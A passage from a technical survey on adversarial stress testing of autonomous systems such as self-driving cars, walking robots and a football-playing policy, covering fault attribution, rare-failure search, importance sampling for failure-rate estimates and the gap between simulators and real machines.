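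The researchers then ran 1,000 episodes with each challenger. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than 25% of the steps. In one collision, it failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

Whether a car has broken the rules depends on the numbers used in them. Corso, Du and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With their other values, this gives a safe distance of 9 metres at 11.1 metres per second. A response time of one second increases it to 22 metres. A car travelling at that speed and still not braking 10 metres from an obstacle has broken the rules with the one-second response time, but not with a response time of zero.

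Being at fault under such rules is also different from being able to avoid the failure. The car that failed to stop had received false sensor readings from the challenger. The rules apply to what was actually in front of it, but a better policy with the same false readings might not have braked either, so the repair may have to be a better sensor. Conversely, a car can obey every rule and still hit someone whom an alert driver would have avoided.

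Other tests check whether the car could have avoided the collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) examines the last two seconds before impact. It calls the collision avoidable if, at any moment checked, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop (14.5 metres at 13 metres per second). The paper describes the result as only weak evidence of a correctable fault. For example, clear road ahead does not help a car that is about to be hit from behind, and a mistake made three seconds before the crash falls outside the window.

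*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tries a fixed list of manoeuvres for the tested car in each collision and discards the collision if they all end in a crash. Testers therefore have at least one manoeuvre that avoids each collision they keep. But a driver who doesn't yet know what the other car will do may have no reason to choose that manoeuvre.

A third approach compares the tested car with a competent driver. UN Regulation 157 on automated driving uses the idea of a careful and competent driver, which researchers have turned into computer models. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) put such a model in the tested car's place and attribute a collision to the tested system if the model would have avoided it. They train their challenger to cause collisions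 of this kind.

| Driver model | Collisions it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model, from the UN regulation | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful and competent driver | 79.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

For the remaining 24% of collisions, the verdict depends on which model the tester chooses. The best rival method reached about half the 88.7%, but its developers had designed it to cause collisions, attributable or not. On roundabouts, the share under the UN model fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the reference driver mainly brakes in a straight line, which resolves fewer conflicts on a curve. A human driver might have steered away from some of the collisions that count as unavoidable under the model.

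These tests sort collisions after they happen or reward the challenger for causing the right kind. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the challenger away from unavoidable collisions at every step. It trains a network to estimate whether the tested car could still escape if it drove as well as possible from then on. The challenger, which drives another car, considers only the 20 moves, out of 3,969, that a model of human driving rates as most likely. It picks the one that brings it closest to the tested car while leaving an escape. A move that leaves no escape receives a heavy penalty.

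If the estimate is correct and the challenger always has such a move, only the tested car's own action can make a crash inevitable. But the network learned from 300,000 recorded interactions, so it may be wrong in the unusual situations the challenger creates.

All these methods judge one episode at a time, so they don't measure how preventing a failure would affect other episodes. Some of the sudden-manoeuvre collisions in the ACAS X study were avoidable, in that the developers could have made the system intervene earlier. But earlier intervention would also have produced more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights, so a policy that avoids a particular failure isn't necessarily better overall.

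### Failures of different kinds

Challengers tend to repeat their first successful attack, because training makes whatever earned the most reward more frequent and the challenger then collects fewer examples of other attacks. Adaptive stress testing adds to this tendency because it searches for a single sequence. Once it has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one.

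In a second experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso, Du and colleagues asked for 25 failures. With the ordinary reward, all 25 were of the same type, in which a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. They then gave the challenger extra reward for failures that differed from earlier ones. The method compares two failures by dividing each path into the same number of segments, finding the centre of each segment, and averaging the distances between matching centres.

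| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The new reward uncovered two faults that the old one had missed, but most failures were still of the original type. The measure counts two failures as different if the pedestrians walk up to a stopped car by very different routes, even though an engineer would learn the same thing from both. Testers can also change the challenger's reward, as Shi and colleagues did to find different failures in ANYmal.

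**Sampling failures in proportion to their probability.** Another remedy is to give up looking for a single best failure and draw samples from all of them, so that common failures appear often and rare ones seldom. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer prove that a challenger does this if it chooses each disturbance with probability

*p*(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′) / *v*(*s*)

where *v*(*s*) is the probability of failure from the present state and *v*(*s*′) is the probability after the disturbance. Suppose a driver brakes hard in 1% of cases, and this raises the chance of a collision from 2% to 50%. The challenger should then make the driver brake hard with probability 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.02 = 25%.

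Finding *v* is difficult. For two cars, the researchers divided positions and speeds into a grid and worked backwards from the collisions. For five cars, the grid would have been too large, so they solved each pair of cars separately and trained a network to combine the answers. The table shows the results for five cars. Log-likelihoods closer to zero mean more probable disturbances.

| Method | Episodes ending in failure | Average log-likelihood |
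|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the disturbance model | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Estimated *v* | 22.2% | −0.95 |

Making every disturbance equally likely finds 30 times as many failures as random sampling, but those failures are very improbable. Using the estimated *v* finds many more failures with a much smaller loss of likelihood. With exact values of *v*, every episode would end in a failure wherever one was possible, so the 22.2% failure rate suggests that the estimates were still rough.

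In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) aim for the same distribution without a grid. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into realistic sequences of disturbances. The method starts with ordinary disturbances, simulates them, and measures how close each episode comes to failure. It then retrains the model on the more dangerous sequences and repeats until enough of the model's samples end in failure.

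To check the results, the researchers collected 1,000 real failures for each test system by random sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion episodes and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of these real failures that had a generated failure close by.

| System | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, adaptive stress testing | Samples ending in failure, diffusion model | Samples ending in failure, adaptive stress testing |
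|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.876 | 0.031 | 67% | 91% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.981 | 0.002 | 69% | 41% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused failures more reliably but kept producing nearly the same one. The lander's failures fell into two groups, depending on which way the sensor errors made it drift. Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups among the F-16's failures, so the low coverage there means that the challenger's failures were bunched together, not that it missed a whole type.

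**Keeping an archive.** Sampling failures in proportion to their probability will hardly ever turn up a kind that accounts for one failure in 10,000. An archive gives every kind its own place, however rare. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built one for TiZero, a policy trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, looks for starting positions of the ball and players from which TiZero plays badly.

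The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores each position in the cell where the ball is. At each step, the search takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly, and plays a short stretch of the game from there. It stores the new position if the matching cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

The score is the target's regret, meaning how much better another policy would have done from the same position. The search estimates it with 51 reference policies, each with its own copy of the archive: 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple programs that come with the game. The reference policy and TiZero each play from the position against TiZero. If the reference policy scores a goal and TiZero doesn't, the regret is 1. A position from which every policy concedes a goal has no regret, so the score favours avoidable failures. *Robust Agents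 in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the estimate is a lower bound, because the best possible policy might do better than all 51.

TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average from random positions, but a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions MADRID found. Some of these results may be luck, because the search measured each position only four times and kept the highest scores. The recordings, which are more convincing, show TiZero passing to teammates who were clearly offside, shooting into its own goal, and failing to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. From the same positions, the reference policies avoided the offside pass and often scored on the counter-attack where TiZero had scored an own goal.

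Samvelyan and colleagues identified these mistakes by watching the highest-scoring positions, because the archive records where the ball was but not what went wrong. The same offside mistake can therefore fill many cells, and when two different mistakes happen with the ball in the same place, the archive keeps only one. In their search for difficult robot scenes, Zhao and colleagues grouped failures by the model's internal activity, which may be closer to the cause but is harder for a person to interpret.

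Recent attempts to better direct archive searches have had mixed results. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that varying an archive entry would produce new entries that stay there for a long time. They found some in a simulated arm and two walking tasks, but a search that favoured entries with those signs did no better than picking at random, and a strong preference made the search worse.

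Concentrating on the hardest cases carries a similar risk. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the most difficult tasks but warns that these may not expose a policy's failures. It recommends spreading tests evenly over the whole range of conditions when testers don't know where the failures are.

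## Finding and counting failures that almost never occur

A challenger learns by comparing episodes that earned different rewards. Suppose it receives 1 when the policy fails and 0 otherwise, and the policy fails once in 110,000 episodes. If the challenger trains on batches of 1,000 episodes, about 99% of its early batches contain no failure. Every episode in such a batch earns 0, so the challenger can't learn which disturbances work better and keeps choosing them more or less at random. A miss distance can guide the search before the first failure, but testers don't always have a good one.

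A single failure reveals little about its cause, because the episode may contain hundreds of disturbances that had nothing to do with the outcome. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. They trained a challenger to drive the eight cars nearest to a simulated self-driving car, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm made no progress on this task.

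Uesato and colleagues had the same difficulty with their simulated humanoid, which trained for just under 300,000 episodes. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, 300,000 random tests would produce two or three falls, far too few to teach a network which starting poses are dangerous.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A policy fails much more often during training than afterwards, and the training log contains those failures. Uesato and colleagues used the log to train a failure predictor, a network *f*(*x*, θ) that estimates the probability that version θ of the policy fails from starting condition *x*. θ records how far training had progressed and how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the policy's actions. They left out the earliest part of training, when the policy failed very often, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the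 simulated car. They call this a continuation approach because the predictor learns from versions that fail often and is then applied to one that rarely fails.

Suppose the failure probability is the danger of the start multiplied by the weakness of the version:

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(θ)

If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes contains 1,000 times as many failures to learn *g* from. The predictor's estimate of *h* may still be wrong for the final version, but that error doesn't affect the search, which only requires ranking starts by how dangerous they are.

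The search draws 10,000 candidate poses for the humanoid, or 1,000 candidate tracks for the car, from the same distribution that random testing uses. It runs the policy only on the candidate with the highest predicted failure probability, then draws a new set and repeats until the policy fails. Drawing new candidates stops the search from getting stuck on a harmless one, which the predictor can rate highest by mistake. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest method would be to test the most dangerous candidate repeatedly.

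The challenger in this method only chooses the start, and it can't create conditions that random testing would never produce. The humanoid's poses also came from recordings in which another policy stayed upright, so a better policy could have avoided the falls.

Uesato and colleagues tested five policies in each task. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as a median with the range in brackets.

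| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying training failures | No better than random | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Speed-up from the predictor | 198 times (65–250) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The savings in time are smaller because the predictor has to be trained first. Random testing needed 77 hours on average to make a typical humanoid fall. The predictor needed 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, so the whole process was 61 times faster. For driving, the total speed-up was 27 times. The search doesn't depend heavily on the number of candidates. With a tenth as many, the median for the humanoid rose from 33 episodes to 173, still less than 1/600 of the number random testing needed.

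The replay method reruns the starts that caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. It is easy to set up and usually beat random testing on the humanoid. But a policy can learn to handle the starts it failed on without losing the underlying weakness. One of the five humanoids passed every replayed start, although it still fell from others. In driving, the policy had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could appear in the test. The final policy passed all of those. A tester using only replay would have judged both policies safe. The predictor can do better because it generalises from the recorded failures to starts the policy has never encountered.

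### When early failures don't resemble later ones

The method depends on weak and strong versions of a policy failing in related ways. Suppose early versions of a humanoid fall whenever their feet start too close together, and the final version falls only when it starts with a twisted trunk. A predictor trained on the early falls would select poses with the feet close together for testing. The final policy would pass those tests, and the testers would learn almost nothing about twisted poses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike.

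As a direct check, *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the final versions of three policies on the starts recorded during their training.

| Task | Starts rerun | Failure became a pass | Pass became a failure | Changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.9% |
| Driving from camera images | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 10.0% |

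The percentages look small because most starts passed both times, but the set of failing starts changed a great deal. About 7% of the humanoid's rerun starts, or roughly 750, had failed in training, and the final policy passed nearly 60% of them. It failed from about 700 starts, more than half of which had passed in training. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since policies usually act with added randomness during training.

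Early failures helped predict late ones, but the two were only loosely related. Xu and colleagues trained a standard network on the humanoid's log and tested it on the new results, using pairs of starts in which the final policy failed from one and not the other. The network rated the failing start as more dangerous 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three policies failed in more than 1% of random tests, so the experiment can't show how well the assumption holds for a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes.

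A better predictor can learn more from the same log. The standard network learns only from each episode's start and outcome. DreamTest also learns from the steps recorded in between, and predicts how an episode will unfold from a new start. It ranked the humanoid's starts correctly 80% of the time. Each method then chose 50 starts to test. DreamTest's best searches, which used ten copies of the predictor, found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference on the humanoid could be due to chance.

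Other researchers have kept the simple predictor and changed the search. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, start from a recorded failure and repeatedly change whichever feature most increases the predicted danger. They report finding 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method, which ranks random candidates. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends their search to favour starts that differ from one another.

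However, a search that starts from known failures can find the same ones again, and Xu and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons counted these repeats. They counted only new failures and used the same simple predictor for both searches. Climbing from known failures found more new failures than ranking did in parking (4.8 compared with 2.0) and driving (5.7 compared with 4.2), but slightly fewer on the humanoid (10.8 compared with 11.6). The advantage of the newer search therefore depends on the task.

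### From one failure to a failure rate

The humanoid fell in about one of every 33 tests only because the predictor chose unusually dangerous poses. Importance sampling corrects for this choice to estimate the failure rate in normal use. Testers run dangerous cases more often than they would normally occur, then give each failure proportionally less weight.

Let *p*(*x*) be the natural probability of start *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability with which the testers choose it, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the policy fails from it. The true failure rate is

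*e* = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), summed over every start

Each failure from start *x* counts as *W*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), called its importance weight, and each pass counts as 0. The estimate is the average over all the tests. If testers choose a start ten times as often as it occurs, each failure from it counts as one-tenth. The estimate is correct on average, because

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = *e*

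This holds for any *q* that gives a positive probability to every start from which the policy can fail. The choice of *q* affects only how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to another. The variance of a single test is the average of its squared result minus *e*², which gives

Σ *p*(*x*)² × *f*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) − *e*²

Testers want to make this sum as small as possible, but the values of *q* must add up to 1, so testing one start more often means testing others less. Increasing *q*(*x*) slightly reduces the sum at a rate of *p*(*x*)² × *f*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)². If this rate were higher for one start than for another, the testers could reduce the variance by moving some tests to the first from the second. At the best choice of *q*, the rate is therefore the same for every start, which requires

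*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying *f* by a constant doesn't change *q*, so a predictor that overstates every failure probability by the same factor is just as useful.

Suppose that 0.1% of starts are dangerous and lead to failure with probability 0.01, while the rest do so with probability 1 in 100 million. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.00000001, or about 1 in 100,000. Each group's share of the tests should be proportional to how common the group is times the square root of its failure probability. This product is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 for the dangerous starts and 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001 for the rest, so about half the tests should go to the dangerous starts.

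| | Dangerous starts | All other starts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 2 |

The variance of one random test is about *e*, or 1 × 10⁻⁵. With the new shares it is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, 250 times lower. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million random episodes, compared with 40,000 weighted ones.

Using half the tests on starts that almost never fail limits the weight of any failure found there. If testers instead chose starts in direct proportion to *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), only 0.1% of the tests would go to these starts, a failure from one of them would have a weight of about 1,000, and the variance would be exactly the same as in random testing. The square root balances the benefit of seeing more failures against the risk of an occasional failure with a very large weight. It is needed because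 the outcome is uncertain even when the start is known. If the start and the disturbances together determine the outcome, *f* is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the best method is to sample failures in proportion to their natural probability.

Uesato and colleagues apply the rule by drawing a start at random and keeping it with probability √*f*(*x*). In the example, they would keep one in 10 of the dangerous starts and one in 10,000 of the others. Rejecting a start takes almost no computation because the simulator doesn't have to run.

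They measured how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

These savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure. A search can concentrate on the most dangerous starts, but an estimate must also include the moderately dangerous ones, which may contribute much of the total risk because they are more common.

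Estimating failure rates also helps developers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid's policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 episodes in total, so it couldn't rank those 36. Using importance sampling, the researchers chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked on average. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so the final version, which developers often use, wasn't necessarily the most reliable. The researchers suggest that falls had become too rare for training to reduce them consistently.

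### Estimates that are too low, with no warning

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average across repeated runs, but testers normally run it once, and that one result can be badly wrong if they have overlooked a kind of failure.

Suppose the drone from the earlier example flies between two walls and meets a single gust, drawn from the same normal distribution as before. The drone hits the right-hand wall if the gust is 4 or more, and the left-hand wall, which is closer, if it is −3 or less. The testers know only about the right-hand wall, so they draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.

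About half of their tests end in a crash. After 10,000 tests, they estimate a failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 2%. The true rate is 138 in 100,000, or 44 times as high. The estimate is too low because most crashes in service involve the left-hand wall, and the chance that even one of the 10,000 test gusts reaches −3 is about one in 80 million. If one did, it would have a weight of nearly 500 million, and the estimate would be far too high. The method is correct on average only because the average includes these extremely unlikely results.

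*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. If the tests miss an important region of failures, the estimate is very likely to be too low while its measured error looks acceptable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Running more tests of the same kind shrinks the standard error without solving the problem, so the wrong estimate looks more certain.

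Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure probability rather than the probability itself. They train a network to mark out a region that contains every failure and possibly some safe cases, then estimate the probability of the whole region. A less accurate network marks out a larger region, which makes the limit higher but still valid. This guarantee requires that making a disturbance larger never turns a failure into a pass. That assumption may be reasonable when the disturbance is how hard the car ahead brakes, but it is doubtful for a walking robot, because a second push can steady a robot that the first has unbalanced. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that two standard methods can underestimate the failure probability without detection, even when the assumption holds.

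Another safeguard is to draw some of the tests from the natural distribution. If the drone's testers drew the gusts for 1,000 of their 10,000 tests this way, they would have a 74% chance of seeing at least one crash into the left-hand wall. Each such crash would have a weight of about 10, so a single one would raise the estimate from 3 in 100,000 to about 100 in 100,000. The new estimate would be rough, but the testers would know they had missed a type of crash.

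This safeguard works only for fairly common kinds of failure. To rule out an unknown kind that happens once in a million episodes, a tester needs about as many natural tests as random testing would have required. Importance sampling saves effort only to the extent that the predictor or the tester can already locate the failures reasonably well.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor didn't miss much. It had learned from weaker policies, so it tended to overestimate the danger. The humanoid's predictor also gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, which made the tests more likely to include them. Most importantly, the team compared its estimates with 5 million random episodes in driving and 20 million with the humanoid. Few testers will be able to make this comparison, because importance sampling is meant for cases where running that many random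 episodes is impractical.

### Choosing a disturbance at every step

So far the challenger has chosen only the start. When it also chooses a disturbance at each step, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights at every step, so small changes compound. Suppose the natural disturbance at each step is normal with standard deviation 1, and the challenger shifts its mean by 0.3. The weights average 1, but their mean square after *T* steps is e^(0.09 × *T*), which is about 6 after 20 steps and about 66 million after 200. A few episodes then have such large weights that they determine the whole estimate.

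The challenger can avoid much of this by changing the disturbances only in states where they can cause a failure. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a small network that takes in the current state and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. The network can leave the natural distribution almost unchanged in other states.

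The network begins by imitating the natural distribution of disturbances. The method keeps a collection of episodes and runs new ones with the network's disturbances. A new episode always replaces an old one if its weight, adjusted for how close it came to failure, is higher, and sometimes if it is lower. The network then learns to produce disturbances like those in the collection, and the cycle repeats. Over time, the collection comes to resemble the failures that would occur naturally.

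Delecki and colleagues tested four systems with failure rates between about 2 and 7 in 100,000. They gave each method 50,000 episodes and repeated the test ten times. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true rate, which they measured with 10 million random episodes.

| Method | Balancing a pendulum | Car at a pedestrian crossing | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground collision avoidance |
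|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent disturbances | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The "true" failure rate for the pendulum is estimated from only about 200 failures, so it has a standard error of about 7%. This experiment therefore can't reliably distinguish an error of 6% from a smaller one.

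The cross-entropy method, a standard technique, repeatedly moves the test distribution towards the disturbances that came closest to causing a failure. This version uses the same distribution in every state. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates averaged 54% below the true failure rate and varied little between the ten trials. Testers who repeated the procedure would therefore have been reassured by the similar results, even though the method was missing half of the failures.

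### Intervening only at critical moments

Rare failures are especially hard to study in driving because long stretches of ordinary traffic separate the few moments when another car could cause a crash. Feng and colleagues remove these stretches from the challenger's training data. They define a state as uncritical if nothing the other cars do next can change the chance of a crash, but in practice they rely on a deliberately generous estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second. They delete the states where this estimate is zero or very low and join the remaining ones together, so the reward for a crash passes directly from one critical moment to the one before it.

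Feng and colleagues call the method dense deep reinforcement learning. In their test with eight surrounding cars, it removed 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. The challenger that had made no progress with the full data now learned to cause crashes. They prove that deleting uncritical steps doesn't change the average direction of learning and never makes learning noisier. Unlike the continuation approach, this method doesn't need weaker versions of the policy, but it needs a way to recognise critical moments.

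To estimate a crash rate, the challenger controls only the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. Otherwise, all the cars follow a model of human traffic, so most steps have a weight of 1 and the product of the weights stays manageable. Each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. With random traffic, it would take 190 million tests to get a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

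Feng and colleagues also found that training can teach the challenger to miss some crashes. The challenger receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight, because crashes with large weights make the estimate unreliable. If the challenger learns from traffic that it controls, it can avoid the penalty by almost never causing high-weight crashes, which then disappear from its training data. In the experiment, the challenger caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like success, but its tests underestimated the true crash rate. The researchers solved the problem by collecting all the training data with a fixed rule, under which the threatening car made its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

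The corrected method was checked against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. About 37 of these tests resulted in a crash, a rate of about 1.6 in every 10 million. That is enough to confirm the overall crash rate to within about a third, but it provides little information about the rarest types of crash.

The team then put a real self-driving car on two test tracks in Michigan. Software sent it the positions of virtual cars, and it responded as if they were on the road. The crash rate estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would have required more than 20 million tests on each in ordinary traffic. Nobody could check these results by running 20 million real tests. The virtual cars followed a simplified model of human driving, so the crash rates apply to that simplified traffic, not to public roads.

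Testers can't calculate ordinary importance weights without a disturbance model, as *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out, but they can still look for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to a commercial self-driving truck system, and both methods found failures where random testing found none. The paper then looked for patterns of sensor error shared by the failures, which can help engineers find the cause even when the failure rate is unknown.

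### Weighted tests on real robots

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a learned failure predictor to test a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 on uneven ground. The robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures. The researchers ran about 120,000 weighted episodes instead. They always mixed some uniform sampling into the test distribution so that every terrain in their set had some chance of being tested.

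The same team tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They had time for only 50 trials with each policy, so they chose more of the object positions that the predictor rated as risky. They estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (1.3% to 6.6%).

Because the weights were so unequal, the 50 trials contained less information than 50 ordinary ones. A common measure of this, the effective sample size (Σ*W*)² / Σ*W*², equals the number of trials when all the weights are the same. Here it was 12.4. He and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the same 50 trials, so the intervals can't allow for a kind of failure that never happened in them. The predictor had also guided the training of the improved policy. If it underrated some kind of failure, the policy would have practiced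 avoiding that failure less, and the tests would have been less likely to reveal it.

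## How an unfaithful simulator misleads the search

Most of the failures described so far happened only in a simulator, and most of the failure rates are for simulated machines. How much an engineer can learn from them about the real machine depends on the reality gap, the mismatch between the simulator and the machine. Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Software Engineering for Robotics*, give this gap as one reason field testing is still the gold standard in robotics.

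### Where the simulator and the machine differ

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) classifies the gap between simulation and reality by source, because each source needs a different correction.

**Dynamics and contact.** A simulator computes motion from numbers such as mass, friction, stiffness and motor strength, any of which may be wrong, and it may also leave out a whole mechanism. In the monograph's hypothetical example, robots open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pulls keep stalling, but the robot easily opens a simulated copy of the drawer, because the copy lacks the real drawer's soft-close damper and catch. Changing the simulated friction wouldn't make up for the missing parts. A developer surveyed in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and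 colleagues, 2020) also had a vehicle simulation with no model of the tyres, which made it unrealistic in fast corners and under hard braking.

Real cameras blur images, and depth sensors lose readings on shiny surfaces. Touch is especially hard to simulate because many touch sensors measure how a soft material deforms.

Simulated drivers, pedestrians and pilots follow a model of human behaviour that may be incomplete, as the pilot model was in the ACAS X study.

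A simulator can pause the world while the policy computes its next action, but a real car keeps moving. At 30 metres per second, it travels 3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

A simulator's definition of failure can be wrong even when its physics is perfect. For example, it might count a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the plug would fall out of a real socket.

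These errors can grow during an episode. A slightly wrong friction value puts a foot in a slightly wrong place, the policy reacts to the new position, and a few steps later the simulated robot may be doing something the real one never would.

Legged robots now routinely walk in the real world with policies trained entirely in simulation. Developers usually train these policies under many different values of friction, mass and motor strength so that they tolerate an inaccurate simulator. A policy can therefore work well on the real robot even if the simulator is poor at predicting the rare cases in which the robot falls.

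### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm is a failure found in simulation that doesn't occur on the real system, and a missed failure is one that occurs on the real system but that the simulator doesn't reproduce. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), false alarms lead engineers to try to fix defects that the system doesn't have, and missed failures give them false confidence.

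A simulator can agree with reality on almost every scenario even when most of the failures it shows are false and it misses many of the real ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 scenarios fail in reality, and that the simulator shows 100 failures, of which 5 are real. The simulator is right about 99.99% of the scenarios, but 95% of the failures it shows are false, and it misses half of the real ones.

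| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Passes in the simulator | 5 | 999,895 | 999,900 |

In a million scenarios, the simulator shows 100 failures, of which 95 are false, and misses 5 of the 10 real ones. It still agrees with reality 99.99% of the time, because it is wrong about only 100 scenarios. A simulator that never showed any failure would be useless, but it would agree with reality 99.999% of the time, because it would be wrong about only the 10 real failures.

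Testers therefore need two other measures. Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality, here 5%. Recall is the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, here 50%.

Precision depends on the policy as well as on the simulator. The simulator in the example shows a failure in half of the scenarios that really fail and in about 1 in 10,000 of those that don't. If both rates stay the same while the policy improves, the false alarms take over:

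| Real failures per million scenarios | Real failures the simulator shows | False alarms | Share of simulated failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 100 | 50 | 95 | 66% |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 95 | 99.5% |

A simulator that worked well early in a project can be almost useless for finding the last few failures, even if the simulator itself hasn't changed. Adversarial testing is meant for policies that rarely fail, so it belongs near the bottom of this table.

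### Why a search finds the simulator's errors

Random testers seldom encounter these false alarms. If they run 1,000 of the million scenarios, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing any failure, real or false, and the simulator's result is correct in nearly all of their episodes. A successful challenger concentrates on the 100 scenarios that fail in the simulator. If it visits them equally often, the simulator is wrong in 95% of its episodes. The 99.99% agreement doesn't apply to these episodes because it describes scenarios drawn at random.

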